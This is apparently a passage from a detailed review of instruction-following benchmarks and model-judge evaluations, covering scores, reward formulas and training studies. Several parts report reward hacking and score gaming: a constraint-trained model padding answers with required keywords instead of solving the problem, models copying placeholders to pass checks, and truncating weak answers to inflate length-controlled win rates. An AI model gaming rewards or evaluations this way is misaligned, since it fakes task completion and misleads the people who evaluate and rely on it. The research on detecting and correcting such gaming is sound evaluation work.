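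The ranking differs from that of general ability. In May 2026 Ai2 (2026), the Allen Institute for AI, which made IFBench, compared the scores with Artificial Analysis's overall index:

| Model | IFBench (%) | Overall index |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1 | 57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.9 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Between 54.3 and 58.6 | 57 |

Google's much lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview scored 77.2%, practically the same as the Pro model. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis attributes this to where companies put their effort. He says training on coding and tool use tends to help with other tasks but rarely improves precise instruction following. His explanation fits the way scores cluster by company, but he is an outsider, and confirming it would require the companies' training data.

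### IFEval++: changed prompts and flawed cases

Dong and colleagues tested whether models that do well on IFEval still do well when the prompts change slightly. For each of the 541 prompts they had a language model write nine variants, three of each kind:

- Three reword the request but keep the same constraints.
- Three add a harmless extra requirement, which the scoring ignores.
- Three change the task or the value in a constraint, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words".

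The reliable@10 score is the share of ten-prompt groups in which the model passes every prompt under strict scoring. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original prompts but 78.4% on reliable@10, and GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from 61.6% to 27.9%.

Part of this fall is arithmetic. A model that passed every prompt with an independent probability of 95.9% would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, so its failures are concentrated in certain groups of prompts, and most of the other groups are very safe. To see what the changes themselves do, it helps to compare ten variants with ten attempts at the same prompt, which the researchers measured for four models. Three of them are shown here:

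| Model | One attempt | Same prompt, all ten passed | Ten variants, all passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 85.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0 | 53.0 | 34.8 |

The variants lowered each model's score by 12 to 18 points more than repetition alone did. Simple rewording lowered scores less than the other changes. GPT-5 passed the original prompt and all three rewordings in 90.4% of groups, but passed the original and all three prompts with an extra requirement in only 86.5%. The variants therefore partly test whether a model can handle harder prompts, as well as whether it is consistent.

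The team also found mistakes in IFEval itself, and corrected them before running their tests. Their list names 49 cases, or 9% of the prompts. In 29 of these the fault is mild, because the prompt demands all capitals or all lower case without mentioning that the checking program also expects English. Others are more serious:

- A prompt wants the letter "o" at least six times, but the program passes only answers with fewer than six.
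- A prompt tells the model to repeat a request that contains commas, and also to avoid commas.
- A prompt wants the character "#" at least four times, but the program can count only the letters a to z.

Five prompts in the original IFEval contradict the program that checks the responses, and six more contain incompatible constraints. A model can't pass these 11 prompts, 2% of the total, by obeying the user. A perfect score would therefore be suspicious, and a difference of one or two points between high-scoring models may be due to these prompts.

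### LIFT-Bench: the task and the place

Goldstein and colleagues at AI21 Labs designed LIFT-Bench so that a model could not pass by ignoring the task. They ask for a document on a given topic, usually with an outline, and attach each constraint to one section. For instance, a prompt about the ice hockey world championships requires the history section to be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and explain how the competition began. Programs check the first two requirements in that section alone, and a model judge checks the third.

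Applying constraints to individual sections allows a more precise test. A request for "section 2.1 in French" is more specific than one for "a paragraph in French somewhere", and IFEval's programs can't test for it because they check the answer as a whole. The developers can also vary the number of constraints per section while keeping the topic and outline the same.

Following the outline counts for 10% of the score and all other constraints for 90%. Those other constraints include similar numbers of content questions for the judge and program-checked constraints such as language, keywords and capital letters. An answer that met all the program-checked constraints and none of the judged ones could therefore get about half marks, although Goldstein and colleagues say that an answer that meets every formatting requirement without being a meaningful document would score close to zero. This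 is still a clear improvement on IFEval, where the same answer would get 100%.

The team tested 17 models on 784 prompts. Some prompts had no outline, so that every constraint applied to the whole document, as in IFEval. A score of 1 is perfect:

| Model | Constraints on sections | Constraints on the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
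| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Strong models did much worse when constraints applied to the whole document, even though those prompts had far fewer constraints. The number of constraints doesn't explain the gap, because among prompts with ten or fewer, nearly every model compared still scored lower without an outline.

Conflicting constraints are one possible cause. The developers acknowledge that they don't check whether a task's constraints are compatible, and a requirement to write entirely in capitals may be hard to meet while producing working code. GPT-5.5 scores the same as the far weaker GPT-5 nano, which makes it more likely that something in these prompts, rather than a lack of skill, limits the strong models. Checking a sample of the failures by hand would show whether conflicting constraints are responsible.

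The results are easier to interpret when the constraints apply to sections. As the developers added constraints to short documents, GPT-5 nano's score fell from 0.71 to 0.47, while GPT-5.5's fell only from 0.97 to 0.93. Small models lost points on a section even when the added constraints were in other parts of the document, so keeping track of many requirements at once evidently takes ability.

### Capability or alignment?

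Suppose two models each exceed a 100-word limit on 40% of prompts. One always tries to keep to the limit but miscounts. The other can count, but often ignores the limit because its training favoured long answers. Both score 60% on this constraint, and IFEval can't distinguish them, but some further tests could:

| Test | Expected result for the miscounting model | Expected result for the model that ignores the limit |
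|---|---|---|
| Count the words in a supplied text | Often wrong | Right |
| Check each draft with a word counter and try again | Large improvement | Large improvement |
| Repeat the limit at the end of the prompt | Little change | Improvement |

The miscounting model lacks a capability. The other model can tell what the user wants and can produce it, but produces something else, which is close to what Chen and colleagues called misaligned in their study of Codex. A word counter helps both models, so a company that only wants shorter answers can use one without knowing why the model fails. Someone who wants to know what finetuning changed needs the other two tests.

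Existing results point to both causes. In Dong and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 satisfied constraints that require a certain number of a given letter 97% of the time, while five other strong models did so between 62% and 76% of the time. Those five models added a title in the required format at least 98% of the time, so their trouble with letters is probably a weakness in counting rather than a general failure to follow formal instructions. Letters are hard to count because tokens often contain several of them.

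Other failures look more like unreliable use of an ability the model has. Dong and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 48 writing tasks and changed only the word limit, in steps of ten from 50 to 800. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many answers fail. Any answer that meets the first limit also meets the second, so inability can't explain such a failure. When a program picked the best of three answers to each prompt, Qwen3-8B and even the smaller Qwen3-4B overtook Llama 3.3 70B's single-attempt score on reliable@10. The small models could therefore meet the constraints, but they didn't do so every time.

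Dong and colleagues also tried a general instruction to follow instructions better, and it did not improve the scores. Such a reminder might have helped if the models were unreliable because they gave the constraints too little weight, so that may not be the cause. Repeating the specific limit would be a fairer test.

The Claude models' low IFBench scores may mean that they are worse at the unusual operations the benchmark requires, or that they sacrifice awkward constraints to keep their answers useful. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. It is very hard to write a usable recipe that way, and they observe that many models prioritize the recipe over the constraint. A user who wants to cook would probably be glad of that, but one who is playing a word game would not. IFBench counts the broken constraint as a failure in both cases,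 because its programs check only whether the constraint was met, regardless of why the user set it.

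## Training on constraints and training on reasoning: what each gains and loses

Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3 with constraint-checking programs as the only source of reward. The model then followed constraints far better, but a model judge rated its answers much lower. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, are very good at mathematics, but several studies from 2025 found that they often fail to follow instructions.

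### Reinforcement learning on checkable constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues took requests from Tülu 3's SFT data and attached one to six constraints to each. Some were IFEval's constraints with a wider range of values, and the rest came from their 29 new training types, which do not overlap with IFBench's. They used a list of conflicts to keep contradictory constraints out of the same prompt. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts.

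An answer to a prompt with n constraints earned the reward

$$V=\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,m_i\,w_i$$

where v_i is 1 if the answer meets constraint i and 0 if it does not. The numbers m_i and w_i set how much each constraint counts. If both are always 1, an answer that meets three of four constraints earns 3. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The formula has no term for whether the answer deals with the request.

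These are the scores of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, starting from the version that had finished DPO:

| Test | Before constraint training | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate from a model judge) | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 68.7 | 68.9 |

The model improved even on types of constraint that were not in its training. Its score on IFBench's word constraints, for example, rose from 7% to 48%. With the same prompts and checking programs, reinforcement learning scored ten points higher than DPO on IFEval (89.7 against 79.7), but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench.

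A model can score high on IFEval and still do poorly on other benchmarks. Pyatkin and colleagues also applied the same training directly to the base model Qwen 2.5 7B. It reached 87.8 on IFEval and 53.7 on IFBench, but its AlpacaEval win rate was 1.1% and it scored only 15.3% on GSM8K. They attribute the low scores to the lack of any other post-training.

### What the fall in AlpacaEval means

In one training prompt, the model had to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit. The response also had to include at least 972 words, at least six highlighted passages, the word "interview" at least five times, and the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". An over-trained model repeatedly wrote those five words in bold and did no calculation. This is reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

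The model could still solve such problems, since its GSM8K score fell by only one point. AlpacaEval consists mostly of ordinary requests, so the 12-point fall there suggests that the training also changed how the model responds to prompts without strange constraints. The lower win rate could mean that the answers were worse or only that the judge disliked their style.

To measure quality more directly, Pyatkin and colleagues removed the constraints from the IFEval and IFBench prompts and used GPT-4.1 to score how well each answer addressed the rest of the prompt. The trained model scored lower than the model it started from. But this test is a little unfair to a model that follows the constraints. If a user wants every third word in French, a good answer will look bizarre to a judge that hasn't seen that request.

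Yoon, Seo and colleagues provide better evidence in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026). They repeated the training on Tülu 3 and on two small Qwen3 models, each with reasoning on and off. On average, the models met every constraint on 45% of IFBench prompts, up from 27%, but a judge's quality rating, again without the constraints, fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

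They also tested the models on three benchmarks in which the grader checks individual requirements and knows what the user asked for. The trained models beat their starting versions in only 14 of 45 comparisons, although they should have done well if training had simply made them more obedient. Qwen3-1.7B's scores on ComplexBench fell from 53.6 to 47.4 for requirements about meaning and from 51.1 to 40.9 for requirements about usefulness. Its score for format, the category closest to the training constraints, hardly changed. The lower ratings were therefore at least partly due to worse answers. Nobody has checked Tülu's AlpacaEval answers against a standard other than preference, so it is unknown how much of its 12-point fall on that benchmark has the same cause.

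The problem also affects large commercial and open models. Yoon and colleagues found that models with higher IFBench scores tended to give lower-quality answers to its prompts. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request well when it had no constraint, and three judges rated the answer 9.33 on average. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passes IFBench, but its rating dropped to 2.00. In all three pairs of Olmo 3 models they compared, the version after reinforcement learning met more constraints than the DPO version but gave worse answers, although constraints were only one part of its training.

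Preference optimisation can narrow a model in a similar way. In one experiment in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, DPO trained Qwen 2.5 7B to prefer answers that passed the checks over those that failed. Its IFEval score rose from 71.2 to 75.7, while its score on FollowBench, which includes constraints on content and style, fell from 50.9 to 46.2.

### Rewarding the answer as well as the constraint

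Pyatkin and colleagues' remedy was to add the opinion of a reward model. If V is the reward for constraints and S is the score from Tülu 3's reward model, the combined reward is

$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>7\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0\end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score. With a single constraint worth 1, an answer that meets the constraint earns 2 if the reward model rates it above the threshold and 0.5 if it rates it below. An answer that fails the constraint earns 0 regardless of quality. With several constraints, quality can outweigh one of them, because an answer rated above the threshold that meets two constraints earns 3, while an answer rated below it that meets three earns 2.5.

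The resulting model scored 86.1 on IFEval, 30 on IFBench and 31.6 on AlpacaEval. It recovered 10 of the 12 AlpacaEval points lost in pure constraint training, but kept only 5 of the 11 points gained on IFEval and fewer than 5 of the 19 gained on IFBench. This run lasted 1,100 steps rather than the typical 2,000, so the new reward may not explain the whole difference. A reward model trained on preferences would also be expected to raise the AlpacaEval score, which reflects how much a judge likes the answers and doesn't establish that they were more often right.

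Yoon and colleagues looked for a signal that needs no reward model. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer y to a request x with constraints c is proportional (∝) to the product of two factors:

$$\Pr(y\mid x,c)\;\propto\;\Pr(c\mid x,y)\times\Pr(y\mid x)$$

A likely answer must therefore meet the constraints and also be a natural reply to the request without them. Ordinary constraint training uses a checking program to reward answers that meet the constraints, but it ignores whether they are natural replies to the request.

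They estimate the second factor with the frozen reference model. It sees the request without the constraints, and ℓ is the average log-probability it gives to each token of the answer. Simply rewarding a high ℓ made the model repeat predictable phrases. The researchers therefore had the reference model answer each prompt twice before training, once with the constraints and once without, and used the two values of ℓ as a lower and an upper limit, ℓ₀ and ℓ₁. With v as the share of constraints met, the normal case is

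$$r=\begin{cases}v & \text{if } \ell<\ell_0\\ v+0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1 \text{ and } v>0\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell>\ell_1\end{cases}$$

On average, this reward raised constraint satisfaction from 27% to 35% and left quality at 4.6. When a model met constraints it had previously failed, its quality rating fell by 0.28 points, compared with 2.05 under the ordinary reward. A model can therefore learn to meet constraints with little damage to its answers, at least when it makes less than half of the possible gain. However, the method depends on which answers the reference model treats as natural, and a natural answer may be wrong.

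*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter reward, which requires an answer to pass every check and also requires a model judge to find that it does what the user wanted. The researchers measured cheating with trap prompts that were not part of the reward. In one, the model must write a blog title in double angle brackets, and the prompt shows the word "title" as a placeholder, which a cheating model copies. Adding the judge cut the rate of such tricks from 14.5% to 7.6%. With this training, Qwen 2.5 32B's score on IFEval rose from 79.5 to 87.4, and its average on 12 tests of general ability stayed at 75.3. The traps catch only tricks that the researchers anticipated, so the true rate of cheating may be higher.

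### MathIF: mathematics problems with constraints

None of the constraint training above was meant to improve mathematics. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studies the opposite case, in which developers train models for mathematics and pay little attention to instruction following. Its test, MathIF, adds constraints to 420 problems that range from school arithmetic to the AIME. A third of the prompts have one constraint, a third have two and a third three. The 15 constraint types resemble IFEval's and include word limits, a required language and a fixed closing sentence.

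The researchers tested 23 reasoning models. The first column below gives the share of prompts on which a model met every constraint:

| Model | All constraints met (%) | Correct without constraints (%) | Correct with constraints (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7 | 71.4 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8 | 72.6 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41.4 | 71.2 | 54.1 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.5 | 65.5 | 67.6 |
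| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 9.1 | 46.9 | 37.1 |

Even the best model followed every constraint in only half the prompts. Across all 23 models in Fu and colleagues' comparison, following constraints had a correlation of about +0.77 with correctness when there were no constraints. Models that were better at math usually followed constraints better too, probably because their developers had trained them better in general. This is evidence against the paper's conclusion that models that reason better often follow constraints less.

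The case for a trade-off has to come from comparing a model with itself. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 base models on mathematics in several ways. For supervised finetuning, they used about 18,000 correct solutions by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | All MathIF constraints met (%) | Average on mathematics tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
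| None | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| SFT | 7.9 | 23.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 32.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5 | 28.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with a small reward for marking off the reasoning | 14.5 | 24.8 |

As the model improved at mathematics, the number of prompts on which it obeyed the user's constraints fell by about half, from 67 of 420 for the base model to 32 for the final one. This is a real loss, but from a very low starting point. The mathematics-specialised version of the same model fell only from 41 prompts to 36 after both kinds of training. None of these runs rewarded obedience to a user's constraints, so they show what happens when training neglects it, but they can't show that better reasoning makes disobedience unavoidable.

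### Distance and attention

Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. Models followed instructions less well when they had reasoned for longer, but harder problems also lead to longer reasoning, so this comparison is weak. The researchers therefore made a small model keep reasoning by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. On the same school mathematics problems, the model met fewer constraints the more often they added the word.

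Inserting a reminder of the constraint at the end of the reasoning raised the share of prompts on which Qwen3-32B met all constraints from 43.8% to 59.3%. The model was therefore able to obey on at least 65 prompts where it had previously failed. However, its share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's fell much further, from 51.9% to 30.0%.

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested how reasoning affects instruction following. It compared models' direct answers on IFEval and ComplexBench with their answers after being asked to reason step by step. With reasoning, 13 of 14 models did worse on IFEval and all of them did worse on ComplexBench. Llama 3 8B's IFEval score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%.

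Many of these models had no special training in reasoning. When Li and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions built to reason, the scores differed little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% without its thinking mode and 90.2% with it, while DeepSeek V3 scored 85.2% and the reasoning model R1 scored 83.3%. The large losses are therefore better evidence about the effect of prompting an ordinary model to think aloud than about reasoning models.

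Reading the answers showed that reasoning helped in some cases, such as producing valid JSON or using the letter "q" exactly six times. In others, the models planned the content carefully but did not keep to a simple limit, or added a helpful explanation that broke a rule, such as an English comment in an answer that had to be entirely in another language.

To explain the failures, Li and colleagues measured attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it writes the next one. If C is the set of prompt tokens that state the constraints, and a_j is the attention that one layer of the network gives to token j, averaged over its parts, then the layer's constraint attention at that moment is

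$$\alpha=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C}a_j$$

This number was usually lower after reasoning, and it fell further when reasoning had led to a violation. Some fall is inevitable because attention over all earlier tokens adds up to one, so several hundred tokens of reasoning leave less for each token of the prompt. The difference between successes and failures is more informative, although it doesn't establish that low attention caused the failures.

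Unlike Fu and colleagues, they found no meaningful link between reasoning length and instruction following. The results may differ because IFEval's prompts are mostly short writing tasks, while MathIF's problems can take thousands of tokens to solve, and the "Wait" experiment artificially lengthened the reasoning.

Li and colleagues tried four remedies. Adding a few corrected examples to the prompt often lowered scores, and cut Llama 3.1 70B's IFEval score from 77.3% to 44.5%. Asking a model to review its own answer helped most of the stronger models on IFEval, but usually lowered scores on the more complicated ComplexBench. Letting a model decide whether to reason worked better on ComplexBench. The most reliable remedy was a separate classifier, trained for each model, that predicts whether reasoning will help. But 10 of the 13 models with published IFEval figures still scored lower with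 the classifier than when they answered without reasoning.

### What constraints cost in correct answers

MathIF also found that 21 of the 23 models solved fewer problems when constraints were present. Some constraints make mathematics harder, which could explain the drop. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, designed a test to rule out this explanation. They took problems that a model had already solved, derived five constraints from its successful answer, and added them to the prompt. For example, if the answer had used a certain method and 150 words, the new prompt required both. The model could therefore meet every constraint by repeating its earlier answer.

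Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 96.7% of these mathematics problems, 92.6% of the coding tasks and 85.0% of the questions that require combining facts. Weaker models lost much more, and one 32-billion-parameter model kept only 38% of its coding successes. When the only added requirement on mathematics problems was to use certain keywords, the models used them over 94% of the time but solved 84% of the problems.

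Rewording the problems accounts for part of this loss. As a control, Qi and colleagues reworded the original mathematics problems at greater length without adding any requirements. Qwen3-32B solved 95.5% of these and 91.3% of the problems with constraints, so about half of its loss appeared after rewording alone. The researchers call the effect of rewording negligible, which is hard to accept for this model. GLM-Z1-32B solved 97.9% and 89.9% respectively, so the constraints clearly caused most of its loss.

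Qi and colleagues also measured attention, and found that models attended more to the constraints when their answers failed than when they succeeded. Li counted broken constraints as failures while Qi counted wrong solutions, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. A model may break a constraint because it attends to it too little, or get a problem wrong because the constraint distracts it. Both studies show only that attention correlates with failure.

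### Whether better reasoning has to mean less obedience

Rewarding constraint-following and reasoning together can make a model more obedient, which suggests that reasoning itself does not cause disobedience. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this combination on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to imitate R1's reasoning. The reinforcement learning used prompts with up to five constraints, along with about 6,400 mathematics and science problems rewarded only for correct answers. IFEval rose from 61.7% to 71.7%, and the average on six tests of reasoning and knowledge stayed at 52.0%. Within that average, the AIME 2025 score fell from 38.7% to 36.0%, while the score on a logic test improved.

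Users can switch Qwen3's reasoning on and off, which allows another comparison. Before Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, they measured it in both modes on the three benchmarks with individually graded requirements. With reasoning on, it did better on all nine measures. Its main FollowBench score, for example, was 58.7 with reasoning and 53.8 without. Qi and colleagues name Qwen3 as a model whose developers specifically worked on instruction following. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) adds a little evidence from commercial models, counting 660 violations by GPT-5, 812 by the earlier reasoning model o4-mini and 1,061 by DeepSeek R1.

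Instructions about the reasoning itself are a good test of what happens without such work, because developers usually reward only the final result. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked six open models to reason in a certain language, in capital letters, in JSON or within a word limit. The models complied in 15.6% of their reasoning traces, compared with 57.3% of their answers when the same instructions applied to the answers. None of them ever reasoned in capitals or in JSON. Kwon and colleagues suspect that training had focused too little on the reasoning text.

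Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, tested whether further training could correct this. They let Qwen3-32B reason until it broke the instruction, replaced only the words needed to fix the mistake, and let it continue, repeating the process each time it broke the instruction again. They then trained the model on the corrected words, which averaged fewer than two tokens per correction, with a penalty to keep the rest of its reasoning close to the original. In one version they prepared all corrections in advance, and in the other they made new ones as the model improved.

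| Training of Qwen3-32B | Practised reasoning instructions followed (%) | New kinds followed (%) | Olympiad problems correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2 | 61 |
| Imitating complete GPT-5 responses | 92 | 63 | 43 |
| Reinforcement learning on obedience | 64 | 30 | 60 |
| Corrections prepared in advance | 87 | 68 | 57 |
| Corrections renewed during training | 97 | 34 | 59 |

Obedience rose from 13% to 97%, while mathematics scores fell by about two points, which is within the variation between training runs. Training the model to imitate GPT-5 raised obedience to nearly the same level but lowered mathematics scores by 18 points. The loss in mathematics in this experiment therefore depended mainly on the training method. However, the model with the highest score followed only a third of new kinds of instruction, so much of its gain was specific to the six kinds it was trained on.

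In a final experiment, Yakovleva and colleagues trained the model to use its reasoning to draft an answer, check it against the user's constraint and revise it if necessary. For the three kinds of IFEval constraint it was trained on, accuracy on prompts with a single constraint rose from 85% to 96%. On other kinds, accuracy fell from 93% to 91%. The model detected and revised only 18% of the 631 drafts that broke a constraint, but 62% of those revisions succeeded.

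## Arena-Hard and SOS-Bench: model judges against tests with right answers

Tülu 3's win rate on AlpacaEval fell after constraint training, and we can't tell why from the win rate alone. A rising win rate is just as ambiguous. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) lists 19 papers on post-training methods, eight of which used only model judges for their main-text results. It then compares a judge's scores with results on tests that have right answers.

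### From verdicts to a score

AlpacaEval has 805 requests, which resemble what people typed into an early public chatbot. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every request. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo then reads the two answers in random order and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities:

$$\text{winrate}(m,b)=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[f(z_m,z_b,x)\big]$$

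Here x is a request, z_m and z_b are the answers of the tested model m and the baseline b, and f is the judge's probability that z_m is better. If the probabilities for three requests are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the win rate is 60%. The baseline scores 50% against itself.

Arena-Hard uses more difficult requests. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and sorted them into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as being specific or requiring expert knowledge. The researchers kept the best topics and took two prompts from each of 250 of them, which makes 500. Scoring then works as follows:

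1. The tested model answers each prompt. Its opponent is an early version of GPT-4.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge, first writes its own answer and compares both answers with it. It then gives one of five verdicts, ranging from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better".
3. The judge repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order, which gives 1,000 verdicts in total.
4. A Bradley–Terry model turns the verdicts into a win rate against the early GPT-4. Heavy losses count for more than narrow ones.
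5. To estimate the uncertainty, a program repeatedly draws random samples of the verdicts and recalculates the score.

Testing one model on Arena-Hard costs about $20. Its ranking of 20 models had a correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from people's votes on Chatbot Arena. MT-Bench, an older model-judged test with 80 conversations, had a correlation of 0.90, but it could confidently separate only 23% of pairs of models, compared with 87% for Arena-Hard. A test can therefore put a broad range of models in roughly the right order without being able to distinguish similar ones.

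### Removing the effect of length

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily a model could raise its win rate. They asked models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible:

| Model and style of answer | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 22.9 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, standard | 50.0 | 50.0 |
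| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1, concise | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Claude 2.1, standard | 15.7 | 25.3 |
| Claude 2.1, detailed | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, concise | 13.7 | 23.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, standard | 18.3 | 23.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, detailed | 24.6 | 23.2 |

The length-controlled scores estimate what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. To obtain them, the researchers fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

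$$q=\sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b))}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

The θ terms are the general strengths of the two models. γ_x is the difficulty of the request, and the ψ terms let difficulty affect the two models differently. The middle term is the effect of length. It divides the difference in length by its standard deviation, and the tanh function flattens large differences, because the thousandth extra word should matter less than the hundredth. φ is the regression's weight on length for this pair of models. The researchers then set the middle term to zero and average the result over all requests.

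Suppose that, for one request, the strength and difficulty terms add up to −0.4, φ is 0.8, and the tested model's answer is longer by one standard deviation. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61, and the predicted probability of a win is σ(0.21), or 55%. Without the length term it is σ(−0.4), or 40%.

The correction especially helps models that give short answers. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but Dubois and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07 for the increase, so it may be partly due to chance.

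The regression also creates a new way to cheat. If a model cuts its weak answers down to a few characters, a simple regression attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would win at equal length. A deliberate attack of this kind raised a score from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a small penalty on large values of φ reduced the inflated score to 12.2%.

A more basic problem is that the regression doesn't separate padding from useful detail. If a longer answer wins because it covers a case the shorter one missed, the correction removes some of that advantage too. When a model's answers are nearly always longer than the baseline's, there are few comparisons at equal length to check the estimate against, so the estimate depends heavily on the chosen formula.

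Li and colleagues extended the idea to formatting by adding terms for headings, bold text and lists to Arena-Hard's Bradley–Terry model. Asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5 without this style control, but lowered it from 41.7 to 39.8 with the control. The method works only for features that a program can count, so it can't control for tone.

### What Arena-Hard's judge rewards

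Feuer and colleagues changed Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge graded each pair of answers on five criteria before giving an overall verdict. Most of the tested models were finetuned versions of Llama 3 8B. The researchers then calculated how closely the models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores, and averaged the results over four judges:

| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
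|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The high correlation between style grades and overall verdicts doesn't establish that style decided the verdicts. Correctness also had a high correlation, and the grades overlap a great deal. When the researchers analysed 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o, they found that correctness, completeness and style all depended about equally on one shared factor. The judge may form one overall assessment of an answer and grade every criterion to match. The order of the criteria may also contribute to the correlation for style. Style comes last in the instructions, so the judge would normally write its style grade just before the overall verdict, and a language model's next words depend on what it has just written. Shuffling the criteria would show how much the order matters.

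However, the judges did not apply the definition of good style in their instructions. Under that definition, a good answer uses varied vocabulary and avoids long lists and generic introductions. The judges were also told not to favour longer answers. Yet a finetuned 8-billion-parameter model ranked above GPT-4 with answers that Feuer and colleagues describe as "verbose, didactic, blandly polite".

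A second experiment changed the answers themselves. The researchers took the best-scoring finetuned model and altered all its answers in one way at a time. They edited the facts by hand and had GPT-4o-mini make the other changes, with instructions to leave the facts alone:

| Change to every answer | Fall in the score |
|---|---|
| Fewer different words | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
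| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic and rude | 96% |

The drops are relative to the original score, so a model that started at 40 would fall to about 35 with the factual errors, 15 with the short answers and under 2 with the sarcasm.

This is good evidence that a judge can let a serious mistake pass in an otherwise attractive answer. It is weaker evidence that judges care more about style than truth in general, because the changes differ so much in size. The sarcastic version changes nearly every sentence, following instructions that included "Try to annoy the reader," while the wrong version changes one statement. In the published example, the only mistake in a page-long plan for a chatbot is advising the user not to convert some data to a consistent format, and many human readers would miss it too.

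The short answers also lost content. GPT-4o-mini had instructions to cut "helpful tips" and remove comments from code, and the shortened chatbot plan no longer gives examples of the extra data processing that some questions need. Part of the 63% may therefore reflect less complete answers. A fairer test would make the main conclusion of an answer wrong, so that the mistake mattered as much as the change in tone. The GSM8K comparison between a chat model and a task model came closer to this, because a wrong final number made the whole answer wrong.

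Decoration can also lower a score. When the researchers added references to make another model's answers look authoritative, its score fell by almost half, and the judge often called the references unnecessary.

### Newer judges and their own answers

Judges have since become less sensitive to the order of the answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that order hardly affected five models' verdicts, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that this position bias has almost disappeared from the year's language model judges. However, all five judges tested in the second paper still had a bias related to length.

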